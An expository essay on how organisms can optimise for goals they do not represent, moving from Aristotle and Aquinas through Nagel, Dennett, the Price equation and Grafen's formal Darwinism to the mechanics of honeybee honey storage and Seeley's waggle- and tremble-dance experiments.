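# Optimisation without representation: how behaviour can serve a goal that nothing in the organism represents

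## What it means to optimise, to have a goal and to represent one

Organisms often behave in ways that serve an outcome they give no sign of knowing about. Honeybee workers store honey through the summer, and the colony lives on it in winter, after most of the workers that gathered it have died. A plant has no brain, yet it grows roots and leaves more or less where they will bring in more resources than they take to grow. Biologists describe both in terms of aims, saying that the colony provisions itself and the plant forages. Does anything in the bee or the plant have to know the goal in order to optimise for it?

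In the second book of the *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argues that things can be for an end without deliberation. He first sets out an opposing view. Rain falls because rising vapour cools and turns to water, not to make the corn grow, and teeth may be similar. The front ones come up sharp and the back ones broad by necessity, this happens to suit eating, and creatures whose parts suited them badly died out, as Empedocles had said of his "man-faced ox-progeny". Aristotle replies that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, whereas coincidences are rare. If the arrangement is no coincidence, he concludes, it must be for an end. He says the same of the swallow's nest, the spider's web, the leaves that shade a plant's fruit and the roots that grow down towards nourishment. None of these comes from inquiry or deliberation, but he doesn't count that as an objection,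 because a skilled craft does not deliberate either.

Aristotle's argument assumes that a trait must be due to either coincidence or purpose, but there is a third possibility. A trait can arise by accident, last because its bearers outlive their rivals, and then recur regularly because offspring inherit it. Empedocles, at least as Aristotle reports him, described the dying out but not the inheritance, so Aristotle's objection about regularity was fair against him.

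Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, agreed about the regularity but drew a different conclusion. Weigel's *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* (2024) gives the text of his Fifth Way, the last of five short arguments for the existence of God. Aquinas argues that natural bodies lack intelligence, yet they always or usually act in the same way, so as to obtain what is best. They must therefore reach their end by a tendency and not by chance. But whatever lacks intelligence tends to an end only if something with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. So some intelligent being directs all natural things.

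The arrow analogy simplifies Aquinas's view. An arrow has no tendency of its own to move towards the target, while a natural body, as Weigel notes from another of Aquinas's works, has a nature that acts for an end. The director directs the body by giving it that nature. Aquinas also thought that animals had a basic awareness of things but no intellect able to grasp ends, so a bee could see a flower and still need a director.

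William of Ockham, in the next century, held that final causes belong only to voluntary actions. According to *What Would Thomas Aquinas Say about Intelligent Design*, atheist biologists also recognise a regular tendency in nature towards something good, the filling of ecological niches, but disagree with Aquinas's premise that a thing without cognition needs an intelligent director in order to tend to an end. Testing that premise requires an account of tending to an end that does not already mention a director or a mind.

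### Selection and convergence

A process optimises when it reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some measure, whether or not anything in it represents that measure. One way to optimise is to select among candidates. A plant breeder grows a thousand seedlings, keeps seed from the plants with the highest yields and repeats. Natural selection follows the same pattern without anyone choosing. Alex Flint's AI safety essay *The ground of optimization* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition, which judges optimisation by its results. On this definition, optimisation has happened when some part of the world is in a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would hardly ever have come about on its own. Applying this to organisms would assume that they have preferences, which is in question here, but another ranking can be used instead, such as the number of surviving offspring.

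A process can also optimise by converging on a target despite disturbance. The best-known criteria for this are plasticity and persistence, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended in lectures in 1977 and Okasha (2022) sets out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points. Persistence means that when something pushes the system off course, changes inside it compensate and keep it heading towards the goal. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. The knee-jerk reflex does not qualify because it lacks persistence, as Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. Theorists still build on both criteria. One recent proposal, the "field theory" that *Living systems are targeted* (2025) disputes, attributes plasticity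 and persistence to guidance from outside the system, like that of Aquinas's archer but without a mind.

A marble in a bowl meets these criteria, because it settles at the bottom from any point on the side and returns if someone flicks it away. Nagel did not want to count it as goal-directed, so he added a condition called orthogonality, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Suppes describes it as a demand for independent variables, meaning that no known law of nature ties the value of one to the value of the other. The marble fails this condition because its displacement fixes the force that brings it back, and nothing else in the bowl could have responded differently. In the body, the kidneys' response is separate from the loss of water, since the kidneys can fail and leave the loss uncorrected. Oddly, the condition makes what counts as goal-directed depend on which laws people know, but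 Nagel accepted this. He had pointed out in 1961 that earlier thinkers took falling bodies and rising smoke to be goal-directed, and that improved physics could move a system out of the class.

Flint defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley qualifies, though only weakly, because it recovers from a change of position or speed but a barrier across the slope stops it for good. If the system also includes a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, it can cope with barriers too. Flint treats this difference as one of degree. A satellite does not qualify, because a nudge puts it in a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle does not qualify either, because a water molecule outside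 the bottle has no tendency to return.

Flint's clearest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It takes the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2, starts from x = 1, and repeatedly moves x a small step against the slope, 4x(x² − 2). If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, it still settles on 1.414. Flint says any number will work, but from −1 the program goes to −1.414, and at zero it stops because the slope is zero. The example clearly shows the structure of an optimising system, including the limits of its basin, the range of starting points from which it reaches its target.

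A tree easily passes both tests. It grows from a seed or sapling towards full size, in any of many shapes. It keeps growing if someone moves some of the soil, strips leaves or cuts off a branch, and if cut at the base it can send up a new trunk. Nagel counted a tadpole's growth into a frog as a clear case of goal-direction. A tree shows the same plasticity and persistence, and no simple law fixes how it must respond to a lost branch. Flint looks for a part of the tree that does the optimising and finds none. The DNA is in every cell and does nothing without the cell's machinery. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it doesn't drive the growth of an individual tree.

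So selection and convergence can both shape the same organism, selection over generations and convergence within its lifetime. Each can also occur without the other. The marble converges, although nothing generated alternatives and compared them. A program that uses algebra to find the lowest point of a function in a single step finds the best of infinitely many candidates without following a path that could be disturbed.

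If a marble optimises, then optimising obviously takes no knowledge, so a definition as wide as Flint's makes the answer to the opening question trivial. *Defining optimization* lists this among the difficult cases, since most definitions admit any system with a simple attractor, whereas people are interested in optimisation because it is somehow surprising or impressive. The same text describes a worse possibility, that one could call whatever a system did its target. The remedy is to fix the measure before looking at the outcome. For organisms, reproductive success provides such a measure, so the claim that a bee or a plant optimises could turn out to be false.

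### Goals, functions and cues

Having a goal is a further matter, and Okasha distinguishes three senses of it. In what we can call the endpoint sense, a process has a goal if it tends towards a certain end state, as a salmon's journey tends towards the stream where it hatched or thermoregulation towards a steady temperature. In the psychological sense, which matters to researchers who study animal cognition, behaviour has a goal if it results from a mental representation of that goal and something like a belief about how to achieve it. In the evolutionary sense, biologists treat a trait as a means by which the organism pursues fitness. They say, for example, that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them.

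That last explanation does not assume that the rat knows any such thing. It is an ultimate explanation, which gives the evolutionary reason a behaviour exists. A proximate explanation gives the mechanism that produces the behaviour now. The two answer different questions and do not compete, and much confusion comes from reading one as the other.

Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. In evolutionary terms, they can be said to want the queen's offspring reared instead, if "want" is shorthand for the advantage that led selection to favour the habit. Okasha argues that this is wrong as a proximate explanation, because the bee's nervous system is too simple and the behaviour too rigid, and she is "simply obeying" her hormonal impulses. Egg-eating thus has a goal in the evolutionary sense but not in the psychological sense. Okasha cites no experiment to support the claim about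 the bee's nervous system, and bees may well be capable of more in other tasks. The logical point still holds, because the evolutionary explanation would be the same even if the bee's nervous system were simpler still.

The function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Function and goal often coincide, but a stag's antlers have a function and it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything. Even where a behaviour has both, they can differ. Some freshwater plankton sink and rise over the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright observed in 1973 that artificial lights show they move so as to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright called this the goal of the behaviour and took its function to be a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha suggests that the advantage is more likely to be avoiding predators, but keeps the distinction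 between goal and function. Light is the cue, a condition the animal responds to because it has correlated with something that matters for fitness.

The plankton's goal is a certain brightness in the endpoint sense, and probably to avoid being eaten in the evolutionary sense. A lamp over the tank separates the two goals, because the animals will follow the light whether or not a fish is nearby.

Okasha doubts that the endpoint sense picks out a real kind of process. A biologist who learns how a tadpole becomes a frog learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. People are also prone from an early age to see purpose where there is none, and this may be the only reason we group these processes together. Another difficulty is that a salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up. Its goal then cannot be the state it actually reaches, and its movements alone don't establish what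 the goal was. Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have something in common, it is probably an inner state that represents the endpoint. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to infer goals from behaviour. It is less serious for the claim that organisms optimise, because the measure comes from evolutionary theory and the observer does not have to infer it from the animal's path.

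### Three stances

Daniel Dennett asked what an observer has to assume to predict a system, such as the plankton.

From the physical stance, one uses only the animal's physical constitution and physical law to trace the effect of light through the chemistry of its receptors to the movements that carry it down. From the design stance, one assumes that the animal is built to sink in bright light and is in working order, and predicts that it will be deeper at noon than at midnight, without needing to know the chemistry. From the intentional stance, one treats the animal as a rational agent. One attributes to it the desires it ought to have, given its needs, such as not to be eaten, and the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and situation, such as that fish can see it in bright water. One then predicts that it will go where it is dark, because a rational agent with those beliefs and desires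 would do so.

The higher stances save work, and the intentional stance can suggest things to look for. For example, if the plankton "want" to avoid fish, an observer might check whether they stay near the surface in a lake without fish. But the intentional stance can also mislead. An observer who assumes that the plankton want to avoid fish and can tell that there are none would expect them to ignore the lamp, while one who knows that light is the cue would expect them to sink.

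An as-if agent is a system whose behaviour matches what a rational agent would do, whatever is inside it. Dennett denied that there is a sharp line between real and as-if intentions. He also thought students of animal behaviour would often profit from the intentional stance, a claim Okasha calls "perhaps somewhat optimistic". Whether the stance describes anything real or only helps with prediction is a separate dispute. Either way, a successful prediction from the stance does not establish what mechanism produced the behaviour. Okasha's example is *Portia*, a hunting spider that seems to plan its route, because it takes long detours to reach its prey and loses sight of it on the way. On the account he takes from Louise Barrett, experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view.

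### Representing the world and representing the goal

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour by doing so, and can be wrong. Philosophers disagree about what gives a state this role. Whichever theory is right, an organism might represent its surroundings without representing its goal, and people arguing about animal minds often conflate the two.

A household thermostat shows the difference between having a goal and representing one. In an old-fashioned model, a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms and cools, and a dial sets the temperature at which the heating comes on. If the strip represents anything, it represents the room's current temperature. Holding a candle under it makes that representation wrong, and the thermostat misses its target. The dial setting stands for a temperature the room may not have, and turning the dial changes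 the target. A simpler model has no dial, and its manufacturer has shaped the strip so that it closes the circuit at 18 degrees. This model behaves just like the first one set to 18, but its target is set by how it is built, and no separate part stands for 18 degrees.

Some animals seem to work like the thermostat with the dial. In the mechanism Okasha describes, an inner state represents the goal, and the system compares it with the actual state and adjusts the actual state. He says this accounts for some, but not all, goal-directed behaviour in animals. Flint's concept of retargetability, whether a very small change can give a system a different target, bears on the same difference. Altering a few of a robot's memory cells can make it put a vase somewhere else, just as competently. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place in the valley. A tree is in between, because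 giving it leaves of another shape would require altering the genes in all its cells at once. Easy retargeting is a reasonable sign that a system represents its goal in a particular place, but it is not conclusive, since filing the cheap thermostat's strip would also change its target.

Whether an animal represents its goal also depends on which goal is meant. The plankton must register brightness somehow, and might even have an internal standard for the right brightness. That standard would represent the goal in the endpoint sense, but it would not represent fish, survival or offspring. Aquinas recognised part of this when he held that animals have awareness but do not grasp ends. A worker bee could likewise register that nectar is coming in and that the comb has room, and act on both, without any state that represents winter. To show that she represents the purpose of the honey, one would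 have to find such a state and show that she stores honey because of it.

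## How natural selection fits behaviour to a goal nobody holds

Natural selection can change a trait only when individuals differ in it, offspring tend to inherit the difference, and the difference affects how many offspring an individual leaves. Versions of the trait that lead to more offspring are then passed on more often and become more common. Mutation occasionally adds a new version. Over many generations, this process can fit behaviour closely to the conditions a population lives in.

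In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for the size of the change. The part that describes selection is:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, such as the kilograms of honey a colony stores, and mean z is the population average. Fitness, taken simply as the number of offspring an individual leaves, is w, and mean w is its average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is calculated by multiplying each individual's difference from mean w by its difference from mean z, then averaging the products. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

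The equation follows from counting offspring. Each parent's trait value appears w times in the next generation, so the new mean is the mean of w × z divided by the mean of w. Subtracting the old mean of z leaves the covariance of w and z divided by the mean of w. The full equation has a second term for any average difference between parents and their offspring. That term is zero if inheritance is unbiased.

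The equation holds very widely, but it takes each individual's fitness, w, as given. *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008) compares such statements to accounting identities. Getting from the equation to anything like a goal also requires an account of how the trait affects fitness.

### An invented example: how much honey to store

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a colony storing H kilograms of honey survives the winter with probability 1 − exp(−H/10), so each extra kilogram helps less than the one before. Workers that gather honey are not raising young, so a surviving colony reproduces in proportion to 1 − H/50. The colony's fitness is the product of these two quantities, and it is highest when the colony stores almost exactly 15 kg.

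Now suppose a population starts with equal numbers of colonies that store 5, 15 and 30 kg, and that daughter colonies store as much as their parent.

| Honey stored | Chance of surviving winter | Relative reproduction | Fitness | Share at start | Share after 1 generation | Share after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 33.3% | 27.7% | 1.3% |
| 15 kg | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 33.3% | 42.6% | 96.0% |
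| 30 kg | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 33.3% | 29.7% | 2.7% |

The Price equation gives the same result. Let z be 1 for a 15 kg colony and 0 for any other, so that mean z is the share of 15 kg colonies. At the start, Cov(w, z) is 0.039 and mean w is 0.426. Dividing the covariance by mean w gives 0.092, the rise of about nine percentage points in the first generation. Strong selection can also leave an average almost unchanged. If z is the number of kilograms instead, the mean rises only from 16.67 to 16.69 kg, because colonies at both extremes become rarer.

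Colonies that store too little honey tend to die in winter, and those that store too much raise fewer daughters. Because storing habits are inherited, the population shifts towards the best amount over generations without any step that forecasts winter. Someone who saw only the final population might think the colonies had worked out that amount.

### Why selection produces responses to cues

The Price equation contains no term for how an organism produces its behaviour. Suppose one squirrel buries nuts from compulsion and another because it understands that winter is coming. If they bury equally many in equally good places, and lose the same amount of fitness in doing so, selection favours neither. Selection favours understanding only if the improvement in behaviour adds more to fitness than growing and running the necessary brain takes away.

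Natural selection can usually produce a simple response much more easily than a plan. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay that uses squirrels to make a point about AI, explains why. To hoard as part of a plan to leave descendants, a squirrel would need concepts of winter, food and mating, and would need to understand how they connect. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could have had such a brain. A slight instinct to hide nuts already helped them, and a slightly stronger one helped more.

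Fitness is also a poor direct guide to behaviour. An animal cannot perceive how many descendants an action will bring, and the result usually comes too late to use. A honeybee colony that stores too little honey, for example, may die before it can learn from the mistake. But an animal can detect cues, and if a cue has accompanied success in many earlier generations, a response to it can spread. In this sense, selection builds in information about the past that no individual remembers.

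The response then still follows the cue when the cue no longer predicts the outcome. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but according to the same essay they ignored visible leaks that experimenters had made silent. The essay cites no particular study, so the beaver case is better as an illustration than as evidence. Similarly, sweetness once indicated nutritious food, and people still enjoy it in food that they know harms them.

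Selection can correct such a mismatch, but only after it arises, and often slowly. Suppose that, after the ten generations in the storage example, winters become so mild that survival is 1 − exp(−H/3). Storing 5 kg now gives a fitness of 0.73 and storing 15 kg gives 0.70. The 5 kg colonies have a fitness advantage of about 5 per cent, but they are so rare that they would need nearly ninety generations to become as common as the 15 kg colonies. During that time, most colonies would go on storing food for harsher winters than they now face.

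### Reasons that nobody has

Some ground-nesting birds flutter away from an approaching predator as if they had a broken wing. In a 1983 paper, Daniel Dennett wrote out the reasoning that would justify this, in the voice of the bird. The predator will find the chicks unless something distracts it. It would chase the parent if it thought it could catch her, and it would think so if she seemed unable to fly. Dennett did not believe that any bird thinks this, but he held that the reasoning explains why the display evolved. He called such reasons free-floating rationales because they apply to a trait without anyone having to represent them.

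A free-floating rationale consists of facts about causes. Predators pursue prey that looks injured, the pursuit draws them away from the nest, and chicks survive more often as a result. If one of these had been false, the display would not have spread for this reason. Researchers can therefore investigate a proposed rationale and may find that it is wrong. Like any ultimate explanation, it does not identify the mechanism in the bird that produces the display.

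Dennett went further and claimed that we can only fully understand natural selection itself from the intentional stance, as if "Mother Nature" appreciated these reasons. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that the beliefs in this picture add nothing to the explanation. Suppose we say that Mother Nature wants animals to reproduce and believes that good eyesight helps them survive. In a population that lives in dark caves, she believes instead that eyes waste resources. For her to be mistaken about eyesight, animals with worse eyesight would have to leave more offspring by accident, perhaps because lightning kept hitting the others. This could happen among a handful of animals, but it is extremely unlikely over many animals and generations. So we never need to say that selection favoured a trait because Mother Nature was mistaken about it, and we can say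 that the trait helped without mentioning her beliefs.

Von Bülow somewhat understates the role of chance, which can spread mildly harmful variants through a small population. But calling their spread a false belief held by selection would explain nothing that chance doesn't already explain. A taste for sugar doesn't show that selection once held a false belief either, because sweetness did indicate good food when the taste evolved. A representation must be able to be wrong, so a "belief" that simply matches whatever is true about survival is not a representation.

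Von Bülow also rejects the design stance for selection, because selection was not itself designed. An archaeologist who finds the head of a hammer can infer the shape of the missing handle, since the two parts had to work together, but no one can infer one part of the process of selection from another in this way. He proposes a simpler "selection stance", which treats selection only as a process that persistently filters things for some quality. The higher stances still help us work out which traits benefit an organism. For instance, treating the predator as wanting a meal helps explain why a broken-wing display works. Von Bülow calls his arguments "at best persuasive, not compelling", but the one about belief seems right.

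Dennett may also have credited selection with intentions because he argued that human intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things, derives from natural selection. Nanay (2006) contends that this argument misunderstands how selection works, and von Bülow sees no reason why the source of intentionality should itself have intentionality. Either way, the rationales exist, since what helps an animal reproduce does not depend on anyone appreciating it.

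### What selection can be said to maximise

In the storage example, the population's average fitness rises from 0.43 to 0.54 in ten generations. It could not have fallen, because when fitness itself replaces z in the Price equation, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness, which is never negative. In 1930 the statistician R. A. Fisher stated a far more general result, his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which many biologists took to mean that selection always raises a population's average fitness.

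Selection does not always raise average fitness. It does in the storage example because each daughter colony inherits its parent's fitness exactly and each type's fitness doesn't depend on what other colonies do. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, describes models that lack one of these conditions, in which average fitness falls even though selection is the only force acting. Fisher's theorem holds on a newer reading, which limits it to the change in average fitness that would occur if every gene's average effect on fitness stayed constant. Birch replies that this leaves out part of selection's effect, because selection changes gene frequencies, which can change those average effects.

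Biologists who study behaviour usually expect each organism to act as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, given the options open to it. This makes the organism an as-if agent. What it acts as if it were maximising can't simply be its own number of offspring, because honeybee workers rarely have any.

The standard answer is inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964. An organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance, beyond the population average, that the relative carries the same gene. Suppose a behaviour leaves an animal with one fewer offspring and gives a full sibling, whose relatedness is one half, three more. The net effect is −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, so selection favours the behaviour. Inclusive fitness includes only effects that the animal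 causes, so it excludes nieces that its sister would have raised anyway. A worker bee that stores honey and dies in August may leave no offspring, but the honey helps her mother and sisters survive the winter, and they carry many of her genes.

### Grafen's argument

Alan Grafen's "Formal Darwinism" project tries to give the as-if agent a mathematical basis. Grafen proves links between the Price equation, which tracks genes, and what economists call an optimisation programme, which specifies a set of available options and a quantity to maximise. In biology the options are phenotypes, an organism's possible bodily features and behaviours. Grafen can write down this maximisation problem without assuming that any organism solves it.

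The links depend on two definitions. There is no scope for selection if no gene, real or imaginary, would change in average frequency. There is no potential for selection if no available alternative phenotype would spread if it appeared. In the simplest case, an individual's number of offspring depends only on its own phenotype, and this number is the quantity to maximise.

Suppose every individual already has a best available phenotype. All of them then have the same fitness, so the covariance of fitness with any gene is zero and there is no scope for selection. A mutant with another phenotype would do no better, so there is no potential for selection either. The converse also holds. If no imaginable gene would change in frequency, all individuals must have the same fitness, because otherwise an imagined gene carried only by the fitter individuals would spread. If no alternative phenotype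 would spread either, none is better than what individuals already have, so they are all solving the programme.

These proofs are short, and Grafen calls the results very obvious. The results are more informative when chance is added. The quantity to maximise is then an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average, averaged over the possible conditions and weighted by their probability. An extra daughter colony after a hard winter, when the average colony leaves half a daughter, counts four times as much as one after an easy winter, when the average is two. Grafen also assumes that all individuals face the same risks, though their luck may differ.

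Within the model the same quantity applies to every trait, so selection should lead an animal's organs to work together as if they had a common goal, which can make the animal look like a single agent. The quantity can differ between genes with different patterns of inheritance, and this coordination can then break down. Grafen had already extended the links to social behaviour in 2006, with inclusive fitness in place of an individual's own offspring. That version requires the effects of different social actions on fitness to be additive.

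### Genetic constraint

Inheritance can stop the best phenotype from spreading to a whole population. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection against it. People with no copy lack this protection, and people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. Having one copy is best, but parents who each have one copy pass, on average, two copies to a quarter of their children and none to another quarter. Selection keeps both versions of the gene in the population, so some people always have a worse phenotype.

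This limits what Grafen's links show, but does not refute them. After the gene frequencies stop changing, there is still scope for selection in his sense, because one can imagine a gene that gives protection without anaemia. Birch also considers a population in which everyone has one copy. Everyone then has the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection, but half of the next generation will have an inferior phenotype. Meeting Grafen's conditions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to be at a stable equilibrium.

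Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, argue that the links cannot show that biologists are reasonable to assume that animals maximise fitness. The links would still hold in a world where constraints like this were everywhere and hardly any organism was well designed. Grafen has described such constraints as exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte reply that genes often interact in their effects on fitness, and that if research assuming maximisation succeeds, that success, rather than the links, justifies the assumption.

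Grafen had already written in 2008 that his results do not state when a population can be expected to reach an optimum. He also admitted to some overselling when he replied to commentators in *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014). The links are still useful, and Okasha and Paternotte suggest treating them as conditions that any good definition of fitness should meet.

Peter Hammerstein gave a different reply, comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. Genetic details such as the sickle-cell arrangement may stop the population temporarily, but eventually a mutation that gets round the obstacle moves it on. At the final stop, each organism is doing the best it can given what the others do. This reply holds only if suitable mutations arise and the environment stays the same long enough for them to spread, which are both matters for observation. Grafen cannot use the reply as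 it stands, because his model leaves out mutation.

### Frequency dependence

The value of a trait often depends on how many others have it. A plant that grows extra roots may take water from its neighbours, but if they all do the same, each uses resources to grow the roots and none gains much. Selection can then lower average fitness. In some models, it even brings a population to an equilibrium where fitness is at a minimum. Sarkar argues in *Formal Darwinism* that it is implausible that such selection maximises anything closely related to fitness.

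The usual defence is that average fitness is the wrong measure. A plant that puts a lot of resources into its roots may be doing the best it can against neighbours that do the same. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium when every individual is doing the best it can given what the others do. Birch describes how to fit this into Grafen's approach by counting the current mix of phenotypes as part of the environment that all individuals share. The best option can then change whenever the mix changes, but that may be unavoidable when fitness depends on what others do.

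This answers the objection about average fitness, but it doesn't show that a population will reach such an equilibrium. If three types are related like rock, paper and scissors, each can spread at the expense of another and then give way to the third, indefinitely. Selection favours whichever type does better at the moment, without bringing the organisms any closer to a lasting optimum.

The defensible claim is therefore that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if maximising inclusive fitness among the options open to them, provided that inheritance does not prevent this, conditions last long enough, and the population reaches a stable state. Birch proposes working backwards from particular cases. If a trait is close to the best available, biologists have a reason to think that such requirements were met while it evolved, and can then look for independent evidence that they were.

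## How a honeybee colony stores honey

Selection can favour colonies that store enough honey for winter even if no bee forecasts winter, but this doesn't explain how the bees do it. Biologists have learned much about the mechanism by following nectar through the hive and disturbing the process at particular points, mostly in the western honeybee, *Apis mellifera*.

### From flower to capped cell

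Workers change jobs as they age. Young ones clean cells and feed larvae, those about 12 to 18 days old receive and store nectar, and the oldest forage outside. A forager sucks nectar into her crop, a sac from which she can later bring it back up. How much she fills it is evidence about what foragers maximise. According to *Feeding sugar to honey bees*, a guide from the New South Wales Department of Primary Industries, an enzyme called invertase starts converting the nectar's sucrose to simpler sugars while she is still carrying it.

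A forager's nectar may also lose some of its water on the way home. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of Comb Cell Diameter on Nectar Evaporation Efficiency in Honey Bees* that foragers hold thin films of nectar on their tongues, where it dries. In very hot air they bring up nectar to cool their heads. This concentrates the nectar too, so a bee responding to an overheated head also begins to make honey.

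The forager normally gives her nectar to a younger bee, the receiver, instead of putting it in a cell. She walks about near the hive entrance with her mandibles apart and a drop of nectar showing until a receiver drinks it. The receiver often passes most of the load to other bees before one of them puts it in a cell, and they add more invertase as they hand it on. The forager can leave once her crop is empty.

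Most of the remaining work is drying. Eyer, Neumann and Dietemann (2016), in *A Look into the Cell*, found that foragers near Bern typically brought back nectar that was 31 per cent sugar. Honey is ripe when its water content has fallen to 13–18 per cent. If nectar is roughly 30 per cent sugar and the rest is water, a kilogram contains 300 g of sugar and makes about 360 g of honey at 17 per cent water (300 / 0.83). The bees must evaporate the other 640 g.

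Workers concentrate nectar partly by repeatedly stretching a film of it over the tongue and by painting it onto the walls of empty cells. When more arrives than they can process during the day, they hang drops of it at the tops of empty cells and concentrate them at night. Workers near the entrance fan their wings to move air through the nest, which dries the nectar further. They fan when the nest is too warm or when carbon dioxide builds up, so a worker may help preserve the winter's food because the air around her is stale.

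Yang and colleagues compared ten colonies of western honeybees with ten colonies of eastern honeybees, *Apis cerana*. They gave each colony 2 kg of sugar syrup and two new combs, one with cells about 5.3 mm across and one with cells about 6.4 mm. Neither species preferred one size for storage. The western bees concentrated the syrup more efficiently, especially in the wide cells. The eastern bees did worse in wide cells, but they converted more of the sucrose. Yang and colleagues suggest that fanning explains the difference in drying, because western bees face into the nest and draw air out, while eastern bees face outwards and drive air in. They did not manipulate the fanning, so this is only a plausible guess.

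Moving syrup from cell to cell seems to be part of how workers dry it. Eyer and colleagues CT-scanned combs from three small colonies on five days over a twelve-day period and used the density of the contents to measure the sugar in single cells. By the twelfth day, workers had capped only three of 30 cells that had contained syrup on the first. Of 30 cells that were capped by then, only two had contained anything on the first day. Workers had emptied many cells, and the syrup they removed was more dilute than the syrup they added to other cells.

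Finally, workers seal the cell with wax. Until they do, the concentrated honey can absorb water from damp air and then ferment. Eyer and colleagues found that workers began capping cells while the honey was still drying, and describe this last stage as a race against the damp. They inferred the workers' behaviour from the scans without observing it directly, so the study doesn't show what a worker senses when she starts to cap a cell.

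### Waiting times and dances

A colony's nectar supply can rise within days from several grams a day, when little is in flower, to several kilograms a day (Seeley 1992, *The tremble dance of the honey bee*). If foragers bring in more than the receivers can handle, the foragers have to wait with full crops. No forager can observe the balance between collecting and receiving across the whole colony, but she can register how long she has to search for a receiver.

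Schmickl and Karsai (2017), in *Resilience of honeybee colonies via common stomach*, model a loaded forager's search for a receiver as a random draw from an urn. If there are A loaded foragers and B free receivers, the chance that she finds a receiver on each attempt is B / (A + B). In an invented example with 60 free receivers and 30 loaded foragers, the chance is 2/3 and a forager needs 1.5 attempts on average. With 120 loaded foragers, the chance falls to 1/3 and she needs three attempts on average.

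A single search is poor evidence about the colony. In the first case, about one forager in 27 would fail three times in a row, and in the second, about one in three would succeed on the first try. But when many foragers each respond to their own search, their combined response follows the average result.

Search time also depends on how much empty comb there is, because receivers take longer to come back when empty cells are hard to find. It therefore reflects both the intake of nectar and the space for it. Foragers can use search time as a cue, even though this information is a by-product of queueing and search time did not evolve to carry it.

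A forager who has come from good flowers and quickly finds a receiver tends to perform a waggle dance. On the vertical comb she runs forward while waggling her body, circles back and repeats the run, tracing a figure of eight. The angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the run lasts longer if the food is farther away. If she runs 40 degrees to the right of vertical, the food lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun. *Encoding and decoding* (2025) describes the content of the dance as a vector made up of the distance and direction of the dancer's outbound flight. This vector leads to food and contains nothing about winter, whether or not the dance counts as a representation.

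The dancer makes more runs if the source is richer, and dancing for longer gives her more time to recruit other bees. The bees that follow the dance do not seem to count the runs or compare dancers.

Bees that follow a dance seem to use the distance it indicates. *East Learns from West* (2008) describes a test in which about nine Asian honeybees had learned to visit a feeder 500 m from their hive. The researchers then set out fresh, unscented feeders there and empty ones at 400 m and 600 m. Recruits came to the 500 m station significantly more often than to either of the others. Foragers already feeding there may have attracted some of them, so this test alone does not prove that the recruits used the dance.

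In *Solving the Mystery of the Dancing Honey Bees*, Seeley describes how, in July 1987, he made foragers search longer for a bee to unload them without changing their food. He had two colonies of about 4,000 bees in observation hives in New York State, and 15 marked foragers from each colony visited their own feeder. In one colony he painted a dot on every bee he saw unloading these foragers, and over two days he removed the bees with dots.

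The average search time in that colony rose from 11 to 21 seconds. Before the removal, 11 of the 15 foragers had performed waggle dances, and 23 recruits an hour had come to their feeder. Afterwards only one of the 15 danced, and three recruits an hour came. The untouched colony's feeder drew more than 40 recruits in its first hour that day, so the weather did not cause the drop. The foragers had responded as if much more nectar were coming in, although no more was arriving than before.

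Three of the 15 performed a tremble dance instead. A bee doing this shakes from side to side, turns every second or so and walks slowly over the comb, often for half an hour. Karl von Frisch, who decoded the waggle dance, had described the tremble dance in 1923 and concluded that it conveyed no information to other bees. Seeley began to suspect that the dance recruited bees to receive nectar.

He tested this in 1991 with two feeders, one 350 m north of a hive and one 350 m south of it. The north feeder always had 15 foragers and the same rich syrup, and only the number of bees at the south feeder changed.

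| Stage | Foragers at south feeder | Average search by north-feeder bees | Main dance of north-feeder bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13–19 s | Waggle |
| 2 | 35–40 | 45–51 s | Tremble |
| 3 | 0 | 10–13 s | Waggle |

In 191 observations, most bees that searched for 20 seconds or less performed a waggle dance, and most that searched for 50 seconds or more performed a tremble dance. Those in between tended to do neither. In another test, Seeley put half-strength syrup in one of the feeders. Bees from both feeders then searched for about 40 seconds on average, but only those from the richer one were likely to tremble. So a long search leads to a tremble dance only if the food is good.

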